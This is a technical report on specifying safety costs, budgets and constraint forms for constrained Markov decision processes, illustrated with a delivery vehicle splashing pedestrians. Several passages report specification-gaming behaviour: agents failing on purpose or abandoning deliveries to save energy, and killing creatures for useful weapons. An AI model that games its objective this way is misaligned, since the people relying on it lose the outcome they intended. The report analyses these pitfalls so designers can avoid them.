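# Specifying safety costs for constrained Markov decision processes when the state description is incomplete

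## Constrained Markov decision processes and what the state leaves out

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step, earns reward for doing its task, and must keep a separately measured cost within a limit. Engineers first used CMDPs to run queues and communication networks. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who study how agents can learn by trial and error without causing harm, now use them to state safety requirements, with the cost covering what the agent should avoid.

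Someone has to specify that cost as a number for every state and action. These numbers are hard to choose, and sometimes no choice is adequate because the model's variables leave out the fact that makes the behaviour unsafe.

*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving vehicle that hurries to its goal through puddles and splashes nearby pedestrians. From here on, this report illustrates both difficulties with a version in which a delivery vehicle drives ten laps of a fixed route and passes one puddle on each lap, either fast or slow.

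### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward. At step $t$, the agent in state $s_t$ takes action $a_t$, receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The vehicle's state is its position on the lap. At the puddle, it can pass fast, which earns a reward of 1 for the time saved, or slowly, which earns 0.

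A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T$, and the part of it up to the present step is the history. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

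Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return, averaged over all the trajectories the policy can produce. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. With $\gamma = 1$, every step counts equally, which works when runs have a fixed length, as the ten laps do. In an ordinary MDP, the only goal is to find the policy with the largest expected return. For the vehicle, that policy is simply to drive fast on every lap, for a return of 10.

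A CMDP adds a per-step cost $c(s, a)$ and a budget $d$. Writing $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected accumulated cost, with $c$ in place of $r$ in the formula above, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) uses undiscounted sums of reward and cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) discounts both sums and allows the cost its own discount factor. A designer with several safety concerns can add several costs, each with its own budget. The constraint limits the average cost over runs, which is one of seven forms of constraint in the survey.

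For the vehicle, a designer might first try assigning a cost of 1 to every fast pass and setting $d = 4$, to allow no more than four splashes in ten laps on average.

### Turning the constraint into a weight

Most algorithms for CMDPs do not handle the constraint directly. They attach a weight to it, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, and work with a single objective:

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

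While $\lambda$ stays fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, and the agent faces an ordinary MDP whose reward at each step is $r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$. As Wachi and colleagues point out, the two sums can be merged this way when reward and cost share the same discount factor. The algorithm improves the policy against the combined reward while adjusting $\lambda$, raising it when the expected cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when the expected cost is below the budget.

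In the puddle example, a policy that sees only the position on the lap can choose just the probability $p$ of driving fast at the puddle. Its expected return and expected cost are both $10p$, so the weighted objective is $10p(1-\lambda) + 4\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best policy drives fast every time and produces ten splashes. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the best policy never drives fast. At exactly 1, all policies tie, including the one the designer wanted, $p = 0.4$.

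So the solution is to choose between fast and slow by flipping a weighted coin. An ordinary MDP, which has no constraint, never requires this, because *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that it always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites the often-repeated result that CMDPs have no duality gap, meaning that with the right $\lambda$ the best weighted score equals the best return available within the budget. That holds here (both are 4), but because of the tie, knowing the right $\lambda$ does not single out the right policy. A learner could swing between always fast and always slow, meeting the budget only on average over its training.

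### From telephone networks to safe exploration

Constraints entered the theory of Markov decisions through operations research. *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* (1965) showed that linear programming can solve decision problems with many side constraints, which dynamic programming, the usual method at the time, handles badly. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, takes a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 textbook as the starting point for the study of MDPs with additional constraints. Derman proved there that for a large class of such problems the best policy needs no memory and does not change over time. Kallenberg and Arie Hordijk later showed that in the remaining cases the policy may have to change over time but still needs no memory.

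Most later work cites Altman's (1999) book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In it, a single controller with several objectives minimises one cost while keeping the others under stated bounds. The costs Altman had in mind were delays, loss probabilities and throughput. His *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes the setting, in which networks that had once carried only telephone calls or only data now carried voice, video and data together. Each kind of traffic had its own tolerance for delay and loss, and some networks offered a contract that guaranteed bounds on these quantities for the length of a session.

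Much of the designer's work was already done in that setting. Delay had a standard unit, packet loss had a clear definition, and the contract supplied the budget. A designer who wants to limit how much a vehicle annoys the people on its route has none of these.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate the problem of exploring without accidents. Researchers on constrained learning already commonly used CMDPs, but the paper added an argument for why safety belongs in a constraint. A designer who instead subtracts a penalty for danger from the reward must choose the size of the penalty, and cannot check before running the learning algorithm which size corresponds to the safety requirement. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn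 nothing if it is too large. The vehicle is an extreme case, since a penalty of 0.99 per splash gives ten splashes and a penalty of 1.01 gives none. A fixed penalty also does nothing to keep the agent safe during training, even if the final policy is safe.

They add that a safety requirement is generally met at some level of cost, and reducing the cost below that level brings no useful gain. A budget can express that level, but a penalty cannot, so it still counts a fourth splash against the agent when four are acceptable.

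Their experiments partly support the proposal. On a suite of 18 simulated robot environments, they compared a standard learning algorithm, PPO, with a version that had a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier reduced the average excess over the budget to 2.6% of plain PPO's, but it also reduced the return to 24% of plain PPO's. The comparison also takes the cost function as given. The people who built the environments had already decided what was unsafe and made sure that the simulator could detect it. By default, the simulator assigns a cost of 1 when the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a marked hazard or touching a fragile object, and 0 otherwise.

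Ray and colleagues consider the objection that a badly written cost can produce a dangerous agent just as a badly written reward can, so a constraint only moves the problem of conveying human intentions from one function to another. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and that a separate cost may be easier to reuse, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. This seems to justify keeping the two separate, but it doesn't make the cost easier to write. The formalism has hardly changed since; *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from a reward, a cost, a threshold and a multiplier.

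### Enough for the task, not enough for safety

Suppose the vehicle's designer now asks the residents what they mind. They do not mind an occasional splash, but they will not put up with being splashed on three successive laps.

The recorded state, meaning the variables that the designer put into the model and that the agent can use, holds the vehicle's position on the lap. It does not hold the lap number or any record of earlier splashes. For driving, that is plenty. Position and speed determine where the vehicle will be next and how much time it saves, and knowing what happened two laps ago would not improve the prediction. In the notation above,

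$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

which is exactly what the Markov property requires.

A state can be good enough to predict the future without being good enough to judge safety. Suppose two vehicles arrive at the puddle on their third lap and drive through it fast. One drove slowly on the first two laps, and the other drove fast on both. They are in the same recorded state and take the same action, and the model correctly predicts the same next state for both, but only the second breaks the residents' rule on this lap. The equation above concerns what happens next in the recorded variables, while the rule also depends on how the vehicle drove on earlier laps, which those variables do not record.

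Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced the puddle example, make the same separation (in their version the harm lies in how often the vehicle splashes people, not in successive laps). They assume a state that has every feature the navigation task needs, and say that the side effect is non-Markovian *for that state representation*. The same rule would be Markovian if the state also recorded the number of fast passes in a row, so splashing is not inherently dependent on history. The designer usually has no reason to record that number, because it is irrelevant to the task, and people often discover such side effects only after the system is in use.

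A state description is incomplete in this sense if it lacks something on which safety depends, even if it serves the task well. In the vehicle example, the missing fact can be worked out from the history, but some omitted facts cannot, such as whether anyone was standing by the puddle.

### Three problems for the designer

Low and Kumar identify two weaknesses in the standard CMDP. People find it difficult to put numbers on safety, and a sum of per-step costs may be unable to represent safety when the state is incomplete. The designer also has a third problem to solve before these two, because the formula contains an implicit choice.

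The first is which quantity to limit. The standard constraint limits an expected total, and the first attempt above used it to allow four splashes per run on average. The policy with $p = 0.4$ meets that limit exactly, but a short calculation shows that it also drives fast on three successive laps at some point in about 31% of runs. The residents care about what happens in each run, or perhaps about how often a bad run occurs, and limiting either is a different constraint from limiting the average.

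The designer must also decide whether a splash should have a cost of 1, whether that cost should be the same at noon as at midnight, and whether four is the right budget. Ray and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting that a human selects, and Low and Kumar see no reason why designing a cost should be easier than designing a reward, which researchers already recognise as hard. The residents can look at a record of ten laps and say whether they would complain, but they would probably struggle to say how much each lap contributed to the complaint, which is the kind of judgement needed to set a per-step cost.

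The third problem is that, even if the first two are solved, there may be no per-step cost that captures what the designer means. Suppose F is a fast pass and S is a slow one. The run FFSFFSFFSF is acceptable with seven fast passes, but FFFSSSSSSS is unacceptable with only three. A budget of four fast passes would wrongly reject the first run and allow the second.

A rule can depend on history and still be expressed with per-step costs. For "no more than four splashes in a run", each splash can carry a cost, and the running total records how many have occurred. Ray and colleagues describe the range of constraints that well-designed cost functions can express as "quite vast". That may be so when the designer can choose the state as well as the cost. When the state is fixed, Srivastava and colleagues warn, the penalty for a trajectory may not break down into penalties for its separate steps.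 The rule about three successive laps is one such case. Given the state the vehicle has, no choice of per-step costs can express it.

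## Choosing what the constraint limits: an average, a probability or every step

A vehicle can meet its average budget and still sometimes break the residents' rule. Whether the designer should accept such a vehicle depends on which quantity the constraint limits. Of the seven forms of constraint in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, some limit an average over many runs and others must hold in every run. Some apply to a whole run and others to each step.

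### Averages, probabilities and guarantees

The total cost of a single run is $C = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)$. It varies from run to run because both the environment and the policy can be random. The standard constraint, $J_c(\pi) \le d$, limits the average of $C$, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]$.

A designer who can list the unsafe states, such as all positions inside a marked hazard, can limit the expected number of visits to them. With $U$ for the set of unsafe states, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the constraint is

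$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[s_t \in U]\right] \le d.$$

This is the standard constraint with a cost of 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere.

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a run enters an unsafe state at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$$

A joint constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the whole run. Limiting the probability at each step separately is much weaker. If every step carries an independent 1% risk, a run of 100 steps goes wrong 63% of the time. But joint constraints need runs of limited length, because under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe throughout an infinite run is zero (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023, *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*).

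The designer can also limit the expected cost at each step, with a threshold $d_t$ that may change over time:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t, a_t)] \le d_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

The last three forms in the survey hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. One limits the total cost of every run, and the other two limit the cost of every step in every run, with either a fixed or a changing threshold:

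$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C \le d) = 1, \qquad \mathbb{P}_\pi(c(s_t,a_t) \le d) = 1 \;\;\forall t, \qquad \mathbb{P}_\pi(c(s_t,a_t) \le d_t) = 1 \;\;\forall t$$

A changing threshold suits a speed limit that differs from one stretch of road to the next.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is not among the survey's seven, lies between an average over all runs and a guarantee for each one. It is the average total cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, and the constraint is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$. With $\alpha = 1$, the average covers every run and the constraint is the standard one. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) explains that as $\alpha$ approaches 0, only the most expensive possible run counts, so the constraint becomes the almost-sure limit on the total.

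Some authors use the name CVaR for a different quantity. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues write their CVaR constraint as a limit on the expected excess over the budget, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\max(C - d, 0)] \le \beta$. This expected excess can differ greatly from the usual CVaR, as the next example shows.

### Two policies with the same average

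Suppose each run has 100 steps and each violation costs 1, with no discounting. Policy A commits exactly one violation in every run, at a random step. Policy B commits none in 99 runs out of 100, and one at every step of the remaining run. Both average one violation per run. The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| Quantity limited | Threshold | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 1 | 1, passes | 1, passes |
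| Expected visits to unsafe states | 1 | 1, passes | 1, passes |
| Probability of any violation | 0.05 | 1, fails | 0.01, passes |
| Expected cost at each step | 0.01 | 0.01, passes | 0.01, passes |
| Total cost in every run | 10 | 1, passes | up to 100, fails |
| Cost at each step in every run (fixed or changing threshold) | 0 | up to 1, fails | up to 1, fails |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | 10 | 1, passes | 20, fails |

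A designer cannot distinguish the two policies by their average costs, even by checking the average at each step. If policy A always committed its violation at the same step, its expected cost there would be 1 and it would fail the per-step limit, even though its runs would be no worse.

The chance constraint and the tail constraint give different results. Policy B's worst 5% of runs consist of the 1% with 100 violations and another 4% with none, so they average 20 violations. Which result is right depends on the harm. If the first violation destroys the vehicle, policy B is a hundred times safer than policy A. If each violation exposes the same people to a little more exhaust, policy A is harmless and policy B occasionally makes someone ill. Jiang and colleagues instead limit the expected excess over the budget. With a budget of 10, policy B's expected excess is $0.01 \times 90 = 0.9$, so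 it would pass with $\beta = 1$.

### Replacing one constraint with another

Most available algorithms handle expected totals, so a designer who wants a chance constraint may try to obtain it through one. Let $N$ be the number of violations in a run. Since $N$ is a whole number, $\mathbf{1}[N \ge 1] \le N$ in every run, and averaging both sides over runs gives

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[N].$$

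Wachi and colleagues reach the same bound through Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. A designer who wants violations in at most 5% of runs can therefore assign a cost of 1 to each violation and set the budget to 0.05. The survey describes such a replacement as a conservative approximation, meaning that every policy that meets the new constraint also meets the original, but some policies that the original allows are excluded.

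How many it excludes depends on how violations cluster. The expected number of violations factors as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] = \mathbb{P}_\pi(N \ge 1)\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[N \mid N \ge 1],$$

so the bound is too large by a factor equal to the average number of violations in the runs that have any. For policy A that factor is 1 and the bound is exact. For policy B it is 100. Policy B has violations in 1% of runs, well within the 5% the designer wanted, but it would have to commit twenty times fewer of them to meet the replacement. A robot that gets stuck in a hazard and stays there produces exactly this pattern.

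Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the chance constraint from both sides. A run has at most $T+1$ violations, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_\pi(N \ge 1) \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[N] \le (T+1)\,\delta.$$

The gap between the two budgets grows with the length of the run. Using the conservative budget reduces the return by at most $\hat\lambda\,\delta\,T/(T+1)$, where $\hat\lambda$ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the conservative problem and cost is the fraction of time the agent spends in unsafe states. The loss is therefore small when safety is easy to achieve, but can be large when safety conflicts with the task.

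Discounting makes the replacement even harder, because a violation at the last step counts only $\gamma^T$ and the budget must shrink to $\delta\gamma^T$ to cover it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a thousand steps, that budget is about $0.00004\delta$. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that a constraint on a suitable per-step cost can imply the chance constraint without being equivalent to it.

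The chance constraint can be converted exactly into a constraint on an expected value if the designer is willing to change the state. Schmid and colleagues add a variable that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 when the agent first leaves the safe set. Its expected final value is the probability of a safe run, so the constraint can be placed on that value. The best policy can then be to choose at random between two deterministic policies before the run starts and follow the chosen one throughout.

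Converting between a limit on the total cost and a limit on each step requires more care than the survey suggests. Going from steps to the total is simple. If the expected cost at every step is at most $(1-\gamma)d$, the expected discounted total is at most $d$, because the weights $\gamma^t$ add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this to show that a per-step limit is stricter than a limit on the total.

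In the other direction, Wachi and colleagues prove that a limit on the expected total can be converted into limits on the expected cost at each step. The threshold for each step is the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy, so a designer cannot set it beforehand. Suppose a run has two laps and a budget of one splash. A vehicle may splash on either lap but not on both. Fixed thresholds that allow a splash on either lap must be at least 1 on each, so they also allow a splash on both. The almost-sure versions raise the same difficulty, since the remaining budget differs from run to run and the agent must track it.

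CVaR, the average total cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, is at least the average over all runs and at most the cost of the worst possible run. A limit on the total in every run therefore implies the same limit on CVaR, which implies the same limit on the expected total. A CVaR limit of $d$ also implies the chance constraint that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs cost more than $d$, since otherwise the worst fraction $\alpha$ would average more than $d$.

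### Why the expected total remains the default

The expected total cost is a weighted sum of the average number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The expected return has the same form, so linear programming can solve small problems with known transition probabilities, and a Lagrange multiplier can combine cost and return into one objective. Duality is less straightforward for chance constraints. Chen and colleagues bound the duality gap for policies that see only the current state, but do not show that it is zero. Schmid and colleagues prove that the gap is zero when the policy also sees the extra yes-or-no variable.

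Of 47 methods in the table that Wachi and colleagues compiled, 23 address the expected total and four address joint chance constraints. The open-source libraries they list mostly implement methods for the expected total, with two for the almost-sure total and none for chance constraints.

Stricter constraints also reduce the reward an agent can earn. Jiang and colleagues give an example with three routes, two of which earn 8 at a cost of 5, while the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The cost limit is 4. If only the average cost must stay within the limit, the agent can take an expensive route half the time and earn 5.5 on average. If at most 10% of runs may exceed the limit, it can average 3.5. If the average cost of the worst 10% of runs must stay within the limit, it can average 3.25, and if every run must comply, it can earn only 3.

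Part of this loss comes from the agent's limited information. In a ten-step example from Yang and colleagues, the best reward without a constraint is 25. With a cost limit of 15, policies based only on the current state earn about 15.00 when the limit applies to the average of all runs, 12.07 when it applies to the worst half, and 9.40 when it applies to the worst tenth. Policies that also take into account how high the accumulated cost is, relative to what is usual at that point, earn 15.00, 14.40 and 13.93, because they can take risks when that cost is relatively low and hold back when it is high.

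The expected total may be losing its technical advantage. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for how the probability of a safe run changes with the policy, which lets standard learning methods improve that probability directly. Mestres and colleagues extended a constrained learning method to any constraint that is the expected value of some function of the whole run, including chance constraints. They used it to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and tested the controllers on the real machines. Their guarantees allow for the biased estimates that practical algorithms produce, but Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

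### Rare and severe harm

Chen and colleagues object that a limit on the expected total can permit violations in every run, which is unacceptable if a violation is a collision with a pedestrian. A budget of 1 or more does permit this. The objection matters less when the harm can happen only once per run. If a collision ends the run, the expected number of collisions equals the probability of a collision, so a budget of 0.01 limits both.

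The objection is stronger when severe and minor harms are added together. If a collision costs 100 and scraping the kerb costs 1, an agent that avoids one scrape per run can accept an extra 1% chance of a collision without raising its expected total cost. Giving collisions their own cost and budget prevents this trade, but it does not help when the same kind of violation is minor if it happens once and severe if it happens a hundred times, as with the exhaust.

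Learning is also difficult when the limit on the total is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent then often either fails to improve at its task or ends up over the limit. In a run of thousands of steps, the algorithm has difficulty identifying which actions caused the violation. Violations are also rare enough that a batch of 100 runs from policy B contains none about 37% of the time, so the estimated cost will often be zero. A chance or tail constraint has the same problem, because the learner must estimate it from the same runs.

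Chance constraints also have an unwelcome side effect. Once a run contains a violation, further violations cannot make it count as less safe, so an agent that knows this has no reason to hold back for the rest of the run. We would expect such an agent to follow a policy like Policy B.

An agent may even fail on purpose. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between two actions. One uses no energy and always fails, while the other uses one unit of energy and succeeds half the time. If the designer asks for the lowest average energy use with success in at least 25% of runs, the best policy flips a fair coin between them. It succeeds in 25% of runs, although always taking the second action would succeed in 50%. The paper also reports a simulation of a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. The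 standard method sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy, and took a long, safe route the rest of the time.

Their remedy is to count energy use only in safe runs, so that the agent gains nothing by giving up. Successful deliveries then used 19.7 units of energy instead of 21.8. They recommend this where failure is irreversible, as in an aircraft crash, because the energy saved in a failed run doesn't matter. When failure is reversible, as when an office reaches 26 °C on a summer afternoon, the owner may want to trade some discomfort for lower bills.

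Limits that must hold at every step avoid these trades but may leave the agent with no permitted action. A car already too close to an obstacle cannot satisfy the constraint by braking for one step. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the expected future cost from every state the agent visits, so the agent has to brake earlier. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists two open problems for methods that correct each action to keep the agent inside a safe set: sometimes no correction exists, and sometimes the agent stops making progress.

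### Matching the constraint to the harm

| Type of harm | Suitable constraint | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use, wear or noise that matters only on average | Expected total cost | Single runs may go far over the budget |
| One irreversible event, such as a crash | Probability of any violation, or the expected number if the event ends the run | The agent may fail on purpose if failing saves effort |
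| Harm that builds up within a run, such as repeated exposure of the same people | Average of the worst runs, or the total in every run if no excess is tolerable | A good policy needs to know the cost so far |
| A physical or legal limit at every moment, such as a speed limit | Cost at each step in every run | The agent must act early enough to have a permitted action left |

For the delivery vehicle, the designer might require that at most 5% of runs include splashes on three successive laps. This chance constraint depends on what happens over several laps, so no list of unsafe positions can describe it. A vehicle that sees only its position would have to drive fast with probability just under 0.2, earning a return of about 2. If it also remembered the last two laps, it could drive fast twice, slow down once and repeat, earning 7 without ever breaking the residents' rule.

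## Setting the cost values, the discount and the budget by hand

A designer who settles for a limit on the delivery vehicle's expected total cost must still decide which events carry a cost and how much, how large the budget should be, and whether a late violation counts for less than an early one. The algorithm uses these numbers exactly as given, so a rough guess can change how much harm the agent does and what kind.

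### Counting violations or grading them

The simplest cost is an indicator, which is 1 when the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues' suite of simulated robot environments, uses an indicator by default. Zhang and colleagues use one for all six tasks in their comparison of algorithms. The tasks range from a four-legged robot with a speed limit to a car that must avoid other vehicles. The cost can also be graded. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) mention a cost that varies continuously with the distance to the constraint boundary in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and a designer could also grade by damage or by speed at impact.

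An indicator cost is easy to write and explain because its undiscounted total is the number of unsafe steps. However, it assigns the same cost to slight and severe violations. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), for example, simulated running robots incur a cost of 1 at every step on which they exceed a speed limit, no matter how far they exceed it.

The choice can even change which behaviour looks safer. In one of the six tasks in *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), which are built on the video game Doom, the agent has to climb down into a cave, and its cost is the health it loses in falls. A fall of up to 96 units does no damage, and each unit beyond that takes off 0.1 health points. The table applies this formula and two simpler ones to a descent of 400 units.

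| Way down | Damage formula | Same formula without the 96-unit allowance | Indicator for each harmful fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fall of 400 units | 30.4 | 40 | 1 |
| Four falls of 100 units | 1.6 | 40 | 4 |

The damage formula gives the agent a strong reason to go down in stages, whereas the indicator assigns a lower total cost to one terrible fall than to four minor ones.

A graded cost therefore needs to get the relative sizes of the costs right, as well as their order. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that two costs can rank all trajectories identically and still have different expected values. Suppose a policy produces three equally likely runs and the budget is 2. If the runs cost 0, 1 and 2, the average is 1 and the policy is allowed. If they cost 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same, but the average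 is about 3.7 and the policy is excluded.

Indicator costs also provide little training signal when violations are rare. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a one-step example with a budget of 0. A safe action earns a reward of 0, and an unsafe one earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The agent plans with a learned cost model, which predicts a cost of 0 for both actions because its training data did not include the rare unsafe event. The agent therefore picks the unsafe action for its higher reward. The real cost then raises the Lagrange multiplier at every update, but this does not change the agent's choice because both actions have the same predicted cost.

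A cost that rises as the agent approaches danger would provide a signal before the first accident. However, it would also penalize near misses that hurt nobody, and the total cost would no longer be a count of accidents, so the designer would lose the simplest way to choose a budget.

When an indicator cost is applied at every step, the total also depends on how long the condition lasts. In another HASARD task, the agent loses one health point for each time step it stands on lava. If the designer doubled the number of steps per second without changing the cost per step, one second on lava would incur twice the cost. A cost for an event, such as one splash, should be applied once per event, while a cost for exposure should be a rate multiplied by the length of the step.

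### Putting unlike harms into one sum

Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, along with an aggregate that is either the sum of these costs or an indicator of whether any of them is nonzero. Ray and colleagues used the indicator and a single constraint in their experiments. This choice implicitly sets the relative costs of different harms, because one step inside a hazard incurs the same cost as one step touching a fragile vase, and doing both at once incurs no more than doing either.

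When the weights are explicit, the constraint has the form

$$\sum_i w_i\, n_i(\pi) \le d,$$

where $n_i(\pi)$ is the expected number of times the agent commits harm $i$, and $w_i$ is the cost of committing it once. The agent gains most by spending its budget on whichever harm earns the most reward per unit of cost.

Suppose the delivery vehicle can also mount the kerb at a corner once per lap, which saves three times as much time as driving fast through the puddle. A splash costs 1, mounting the kerb costs $w$, and the budget is 4. Splashing earns a reward of 1 per unit of cost, and mounting the kerb earns $3/w$. With $w = 2.9$, the best policy mounts the kerb about 1.4 times per run on average and never splashes anyone. With $w = 3.1$, it splashes people four times and never mounts the kerb. A designer who feels that mounting the kerb is "about three times as bad" could choose either value,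 so the way they round determines which harm the policy causes.

The exchange rate in HASARD is easy to find. In a task where the agent shoots explosive barrels among wandering neutral creatures, the cost at each step is

$$c = (\text{creatures killed}) + 0.04 \times (\text{health points the agent loses}).$$

Killing one creature therefore has the same cost as losing 25 of the agent's 100 health points. The creatures have between 10 and 100 health points, but killing any of them has a cost of 1, and wounding one without killing it has no cost. Tomilin and colleagues note that some creatures carry weapons that detonate barrels more efficiently, so the agent can kill them for their weapons as a "sacrificial strategy". Whether this is worthwhile under a budget depends on how many extra barrels the weapon lets the agent detonate per unit of cost, and so partly on the choice of 1 for a creature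 and 0.04 for a health point.

A designer can avoid setting exchange rates between harms by giving each harm its own cost and budget. With budgets of four splashes and one mounted kerb, the vehicle uses both in full and earns 7. The algorithm now adjusts two multipliers, which at the solution are 1 for a splash and 3 for the kerb. Their ratio is an exchange rate, but it follows from the budgets and the time saved, so the designer doesn't have to judge how many splashes equal one mounted kerb. The designer still needs a defensible budget for each harm. Tomilin and colleagues leave environments with several constraints to future work.

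### Choosing the budget

Multiplying the cost and the budget by the same positive number $k$ leaves the constraint unchanged:

$$J_{kc}(\pi) \le kd \iff J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

With a single harm, only the ratio of budget to cost matters. A cost of 1 per splash with a budget of 4 allows the same policies as a cost of 10 with a budget of 40. Scaling both the cost and the budget by $k$ makes the best multiplier $k$ times smaller, so the agent faces the same trade-off.

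Scaling the costs and budget by $k$ can still change how a learning algorithm behaves. Suppose the algorithm changes $\lambda$ by $\eta$ times the excess over the budget at each update. With scaled costs, that change is $\eta k(J_c(\pi) - d)$. The weight on each original unit of cost is $k\lambda$, so it changes by $\eta k^2(J_c(\pi) - d)$. Multiplying the cost of each splash and the budget by ten would therefore make the weight move a hundred times as fast unless the designer also adjusted $\eta$. Liu and colleagues warn that the multiplier's learning rate is critical, and that a poor balance between its rate and the policy's usually causes the instability of these methods.

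The budget can also be folded into the costs. Li and colleagues, who learn both the costs and the budget from human judgements, set the threshold to 0 without loss of generality. In an infinite discounted run, subtracting $(1-\gamma)d$ from the cost of every step lowers the total by $d$, so the new total must be at most 0. A budget therefore has meaning only in relation to the costs it limits, and a budget of 4 means four splashes only because each splash costs 1.

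Published budgets are mostly chosen to suit experiments. Ray and colleagues used a budget of 25 for every constrained experiment, in episodes of 1,000 steps, so an agent could spend an average of 2.5% of its steps in unsafe interactions. They used the same budget for wheeled and four-legged robots and for tasks with different hazards. Tomilin and colleagues set their default budgets empirically to make each task a substantial challenge with some margin for error. These budgets are sensible for comparing algorithms, but they don't show how much harm is acceptable.

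How much a budget matters depends on how the best expected return $V(d)$ changes with the budget $d$. $V$ is concave, so each further unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. To see why, suppose an agent tosses a coin before each run to choose between the best policy for a budget of $d_1$ and the best policy for $d_2$. Its average cost is at most $(d_1+d_2)/2$ and its average return is $(V(d_1)+V(d_2))/2$, so $V$ at the midpoint is at least that high. Where $V$ is differentiable, its slope is the optimal multiplier. For the puddle alone, $V(d) = d$ up to a budget of 10, because each permitted splash adds one unit of reward. At 10 the vehicle is driving fast on every lap, so $V$ stays at 10 for larger budgets.

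A designer can use this by checking the multiplier after training. A large value means that a small change in the budget would raise or lower the reward a lot, so the budget is worth rechecking. A value of zero means that the budget isn't restricting the agent, which may be fine or may be a sign that the budget is in the wrong units.

Trained agents follow the theory only loosely. Tomilin and colleagues ran PPO with a Lagrange multiplier under budgets above and below the default. Stricter limits lowered the reward, in some tasks out of proportion to the change in the budget. They also tested a budget of zero, in versions of the tasks where the first violation ended the run or destroyed much of the agent's progress. The agent earned close to nothing in five of the six tasks, although the designers had made sure it could always avoid costs. Because the rules were also harsher, these results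 don't isolate the effect of the budget. In the cave, however, the agent learned to reach the bottom without falling and earned 194, compared with 147 under the default budget. An exact solver could not do better under a tighter limit, so this improvement must come from how the algorithm learned.

### Discounting the cost

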